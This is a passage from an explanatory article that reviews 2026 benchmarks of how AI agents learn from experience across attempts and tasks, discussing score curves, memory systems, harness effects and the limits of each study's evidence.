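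Epoch could not erase people's memories, so it compared their first two playthroughs with their last two. The players knew the first two wouldn't count, which may have made their improvement look larger, although none of them appeared to waste those games.

The harness can affect scores as much as practice does. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the harness condensed its input at 250,000 tokens rather than when it was nearly full. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the same change. Those differences equal about 2.8 and 2.5 of the 21 objectives, as large as most of the gains from practice.

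Epoch also hired an outside firm, Generality Labs, to audit the test. The auditors thought that the game was very well constructed but that the setup made learning harder than necessary. Agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes when they needed long-term strategy. The auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch refused, because it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability it wants to measure, but it accepts that models could probably learn more with a better harness.

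### A working day on one task

Work usually comes with more feedback than a board game. *EdgeBench* (2026), a study by ByteDance's research group Seed, gave five models 134 tasks in software, science, mathematics and other fields, with 12 hours for each task. Human experts would need an average of about 57 hours per task. The models could test their own work and submit it to a separate judge, which scored it on hidden tests.

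The average score over all the tasks followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here *t* is the time spent and S(t) is the best score so far. S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time when the score reaches half the ceiling, and β controls how sharply scores rise around that time. For example, if the ceiling is 60 points, t_mid is 2 hours and β is 0.5, the score is 20 after half an hour, 30 after 2 hours, 40 after 8 hours and 48 after 32 hours. Each step takes four times as long as the one before, and later steps eventually add fewer points. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five models, scored 39.0 points after 2 hours and 51.3 after 12.

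ByteDance's team explains the shape by supposing that a task has many connected parts, and that solving one part helps with its neighbours. If *x* is the share of the achievable score already reached, then

dx / d(ln t) = β × x × (1 − x)

Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, and at the end because little is left. The time is logarithmic because the searching required is assumed to grow rapidly as the parts get harder.

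The fit is close, with an R² of at least 0.997 for every model (1 would be perfect), but it is weak evidence for this explanation. The curve has three adjustable numbers, and it describes an average of best scores so far, which can only go up. Other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with an average error of 0.398 points for the next best and 0.390 for this one. More impressively, curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within a point on average. Scores on single tasks are much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps.

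One agent, for example, had to reproduce the published analysis of the first gravitational wave physicists detected. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The largest jump, from 42.8 to 67.0, came after the judge's feedback identified its estimates of the source's motion as the main weakness and the agent concentrated on them.

A rising best score can also come from luck, because an agent that makes enough attempts will eventually make a good one. To check this, ByteDance's team gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, both as one continuous run and as six separate two-hour runs. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, while the best of the six shorter runs averaged 36.1, so more attempts alone can't explain the improvement. But the continuous runs kept their files as well as their experience, so some of the 6.9-point difference may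 come from having half-finished work to continue rather than from learning.

*EdgeBench* also claims that learning speed doubles about every three months. It defines speed as the points a model gains in its first two hours, measured on 18 tasks where different models start with similar scores, averaging about 7 points. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, gained about eight times as many points as GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025, 221 days earlier. A larger share of newer models' submissions improved on their previous best, though newer models did not always submit more often.

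Newer models clearly improve faster on these tasks, but the doubling time is much less certain because it is based on seven months of releases and 18 tasks. A model that writes code faster or makes fewer mistakes will also gain more points in two hours, even if it learns no more from each piece of feedback. The trend also cannot last, because scores stop at 100. A gain of 12 points could double to 24 and then 48, but a third doubling would take the model past the maximum.

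### From one problem to the next

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use what they learn from one problem on later ones of the same kind. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. Table and column names are deliberately obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Once it has learned the database's quirks, it should need fewer queries. Halfway through, some of the tables change, so the agent also has to notice that part of what it knows is out of date.

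Each system does the task once with its memory of earlier problems and once without. The normalised gain is

gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

where r_with and r_without are the average rewards with and without memory, and r_max is the highest possible reward. Suppose an agent uses 12 of its 15 queries without memory, for a reward of 0.2, and 9 with memory, for a reward of 0.4. If the maximum is 1, it has gained 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, or 25%. A model that already does well without memory gets no credit for that.

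The best result, a 25.4% gain by Claude Sonnet 4.6, was close to this example. The model used plain in-context learning, which keeps the full record of earlier problems in the input. The table compares this method with some of the alternatives. In a notepad system, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 retrieves the stored memories that seem most relevant, and ACE updates a written playbook after every problem.

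| System | Model | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full record | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems. It did beat the notepad with these two models, and it beat ACE, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 did as well as the full record at the same cost. The margins of error are also wide, at plus or minus 9.1 points for GPT-5.4 with the full record.

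The general pattern probably arises because anyone who takes notes has to guess which details will matter. An agent that has seen only electronics may write down that all prices are in cents, then apply that rule to books. With the full record, it can check where the rule came from. The memory systems often stored false generalisations of this kind, or outdated beliefs.

Notes had one advantage with Sonnet 4.6, where the notepad was the best system at carrying knowledge over when the conditions of a task changed, although it adapted less well to new information. The full record is also practical only because each test is short, with tens of problems.

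The systems learned much more on some tasks than on others. Sonnet 4.6 with the full record clearly improved at forecasting sales and mapping which radio channels were in use, but barely improved at poker, programming in an unfamiliar codebase or comparing medical studies. In the medical task, every system seems to have relied on misleading correlations, even though experts had judged the underlying pattern learnable.

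Any agent must make some queries to explore a new database, so the maximum reward may not be reachable in practice, and 25.4% probably understates how much of the possible learning took place. The models also predate Astra, and none of the systems tested could change its weights.

### Assignments that build on one another

The *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is much closer to a job. At least 50 experts wrote 120 tasks for 89 professional roles, each with five levels that an agent has to pass in order. In one task, a company's chips use an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists which later bug fixes affect the chips. It then uses the list to explain a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the chip's security, and writes a notice for customers based on its earlier tests.

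The agents' weights stayed fixed, but they could keep notes and other saved knowledge from one task to the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 42.2% of the levels with one submission each. With feedback on a failed submission and one more try, it passed 47.7% and completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks (23.3%).

These figures don't separate learning from prior skill. An expert engineer might pass the second level without remembering the first, and a poor one might fail it despite remembering everything. The second submission doesn't separate learning from skill either, because it adds both feedback and another attempt. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring what agents retain between tasks would take a matched run that clears the harness's memory before each task, but it doesn't report one.

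The steep fall in pass rates from the first level to the last may also be misleading. With a second attempt, the median system passed the first level in 62.5% of tasks and all five levels in 8.3%. A system with a 62.5% chance of passing each level would pass all five 9.5% of the time, even if it learned nothing and the later levels were no harder. The later levels have longer checklists, so experience may have helped a little by offsetting the extra difficulty. But systems reach the later levels only in tasks they are good at, which could also explain why they did not do worse there.

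Strict grading lowers all the scores. A submission passes only if it meets every item on its checklist, and checklists average 27 items. An AI grader marks the items, and it agreed with human graders on 96.9% of individual items. If its errors were spread at random, more than half of all 27-item checklists would contain at least one, and wrongly marking a single item as unmet is enough to fail a submission that should pass.

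The harness made a large difference here too. Six models each ran in two harnesses. With a second attempt allowed, they passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw.

### Lessons for a new task

*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether solving some mysteries makes a model better at others. The model gets an incomplete story and can ask up to 20 questions to find the hidden explanation. It plays seven of these in a row, with hints that shrink until the last story has none. After each story it is given the solution and a good series of questions. Its weights stay fixed, but the earlier stories remain in its input. The researchers compare its score on the last story with its score on the same story without any earlier stories in its input.

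Qwen 3.6 Plus improved from 24.5 to 37.1 points out of 100. The other four models changed by between −3.8 and +5.9 points, too little to distinguish from no change. The hints helped far more, raising Qwen's score by an average of 50 points over its unaided level. Most of its success on the earlier stories therefore came from the hints rather than from a better way of asking questions.

In a second test, models had to learn a computation from one worked example and apply it to new numbers. Qwen solved 94% of the new problems when the example included an explanation and program code, and 6% when it included only the question and the answer. All seven models tested did better with the explanation and code, by 32 to 90 percentage points. This fits Turing's view that a teacher has to be able to tell a pupil things. But it is less impressive as learning, because a model given the code may only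 need to run it on different numbers.

In a third test, models ran a simulated vending business for a year. Cheng and colleagues did not include a version without earlier experience, so we can't tell from the profits how much the models learned. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro ended one version of the year with a profit of $495, but its running profit averaged -$10 because it recovered late.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of learning across tasks, in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They tested five agents on series of three to five related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks, with 30 minutes for each problem. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, files and results from one problem to the next, while the other started afresh each time. The models' weights were fixed in both cases.

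They measured the quality of the first working solution and the final one, and how early good solutions appeared. For this last measure, a solution that scores 80 after 10 of the 30 minutes counts for two thirds of 80, or 53.3, if nothing better follows. The same solution after 5 minutes counts for 66.7. The table shows how many more points the copies with experience scored than the copies without it.

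| Model | Speed of finding good solutions | First solution | Final solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.0 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | +1.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents found good solutions sooner with experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better ones. The agents with experience led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the allotted time, and by 1.2 points at the deadline.

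Most of the advantage from experience came from a quicker start. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 reached a working solution about nine minutes sooner with experience, probably partly because they could reuse code. When Qin and colleagues adjusted for how soon each agent reached its first solution and how good that solution was, no agent had any advantage left. The agents had learned how to set up this kind of problem, but not how to improve a solution.

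Another experiment, on forecasting energy use, tested whether the content of the lessons mattered. Every agent started each problem afresh, but some received cards on which an agent had summarised earlier experiments, either from the same series of problems or from an unrelated one. Both kinds of card improved the final solutions of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by similar amounts. GPT-5.6 Sol's final solutions were worse with the relevant cards than with the unrelated ones. In one case, a very specific card led Sonnet to keep using a weaker type of forecasting model.

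These series are short, and most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs. The agents with experience tended to gain more speed on the later problems of the artificial series, so longer series might show larger gains. But experience improved the final solutions less for the stronger models from Anthropic and OpenAI than for the same companies' weaker models, perhaps because the stronger models already did well without it. A test on which the stronger models do badly at first would leave more room for experience to help.
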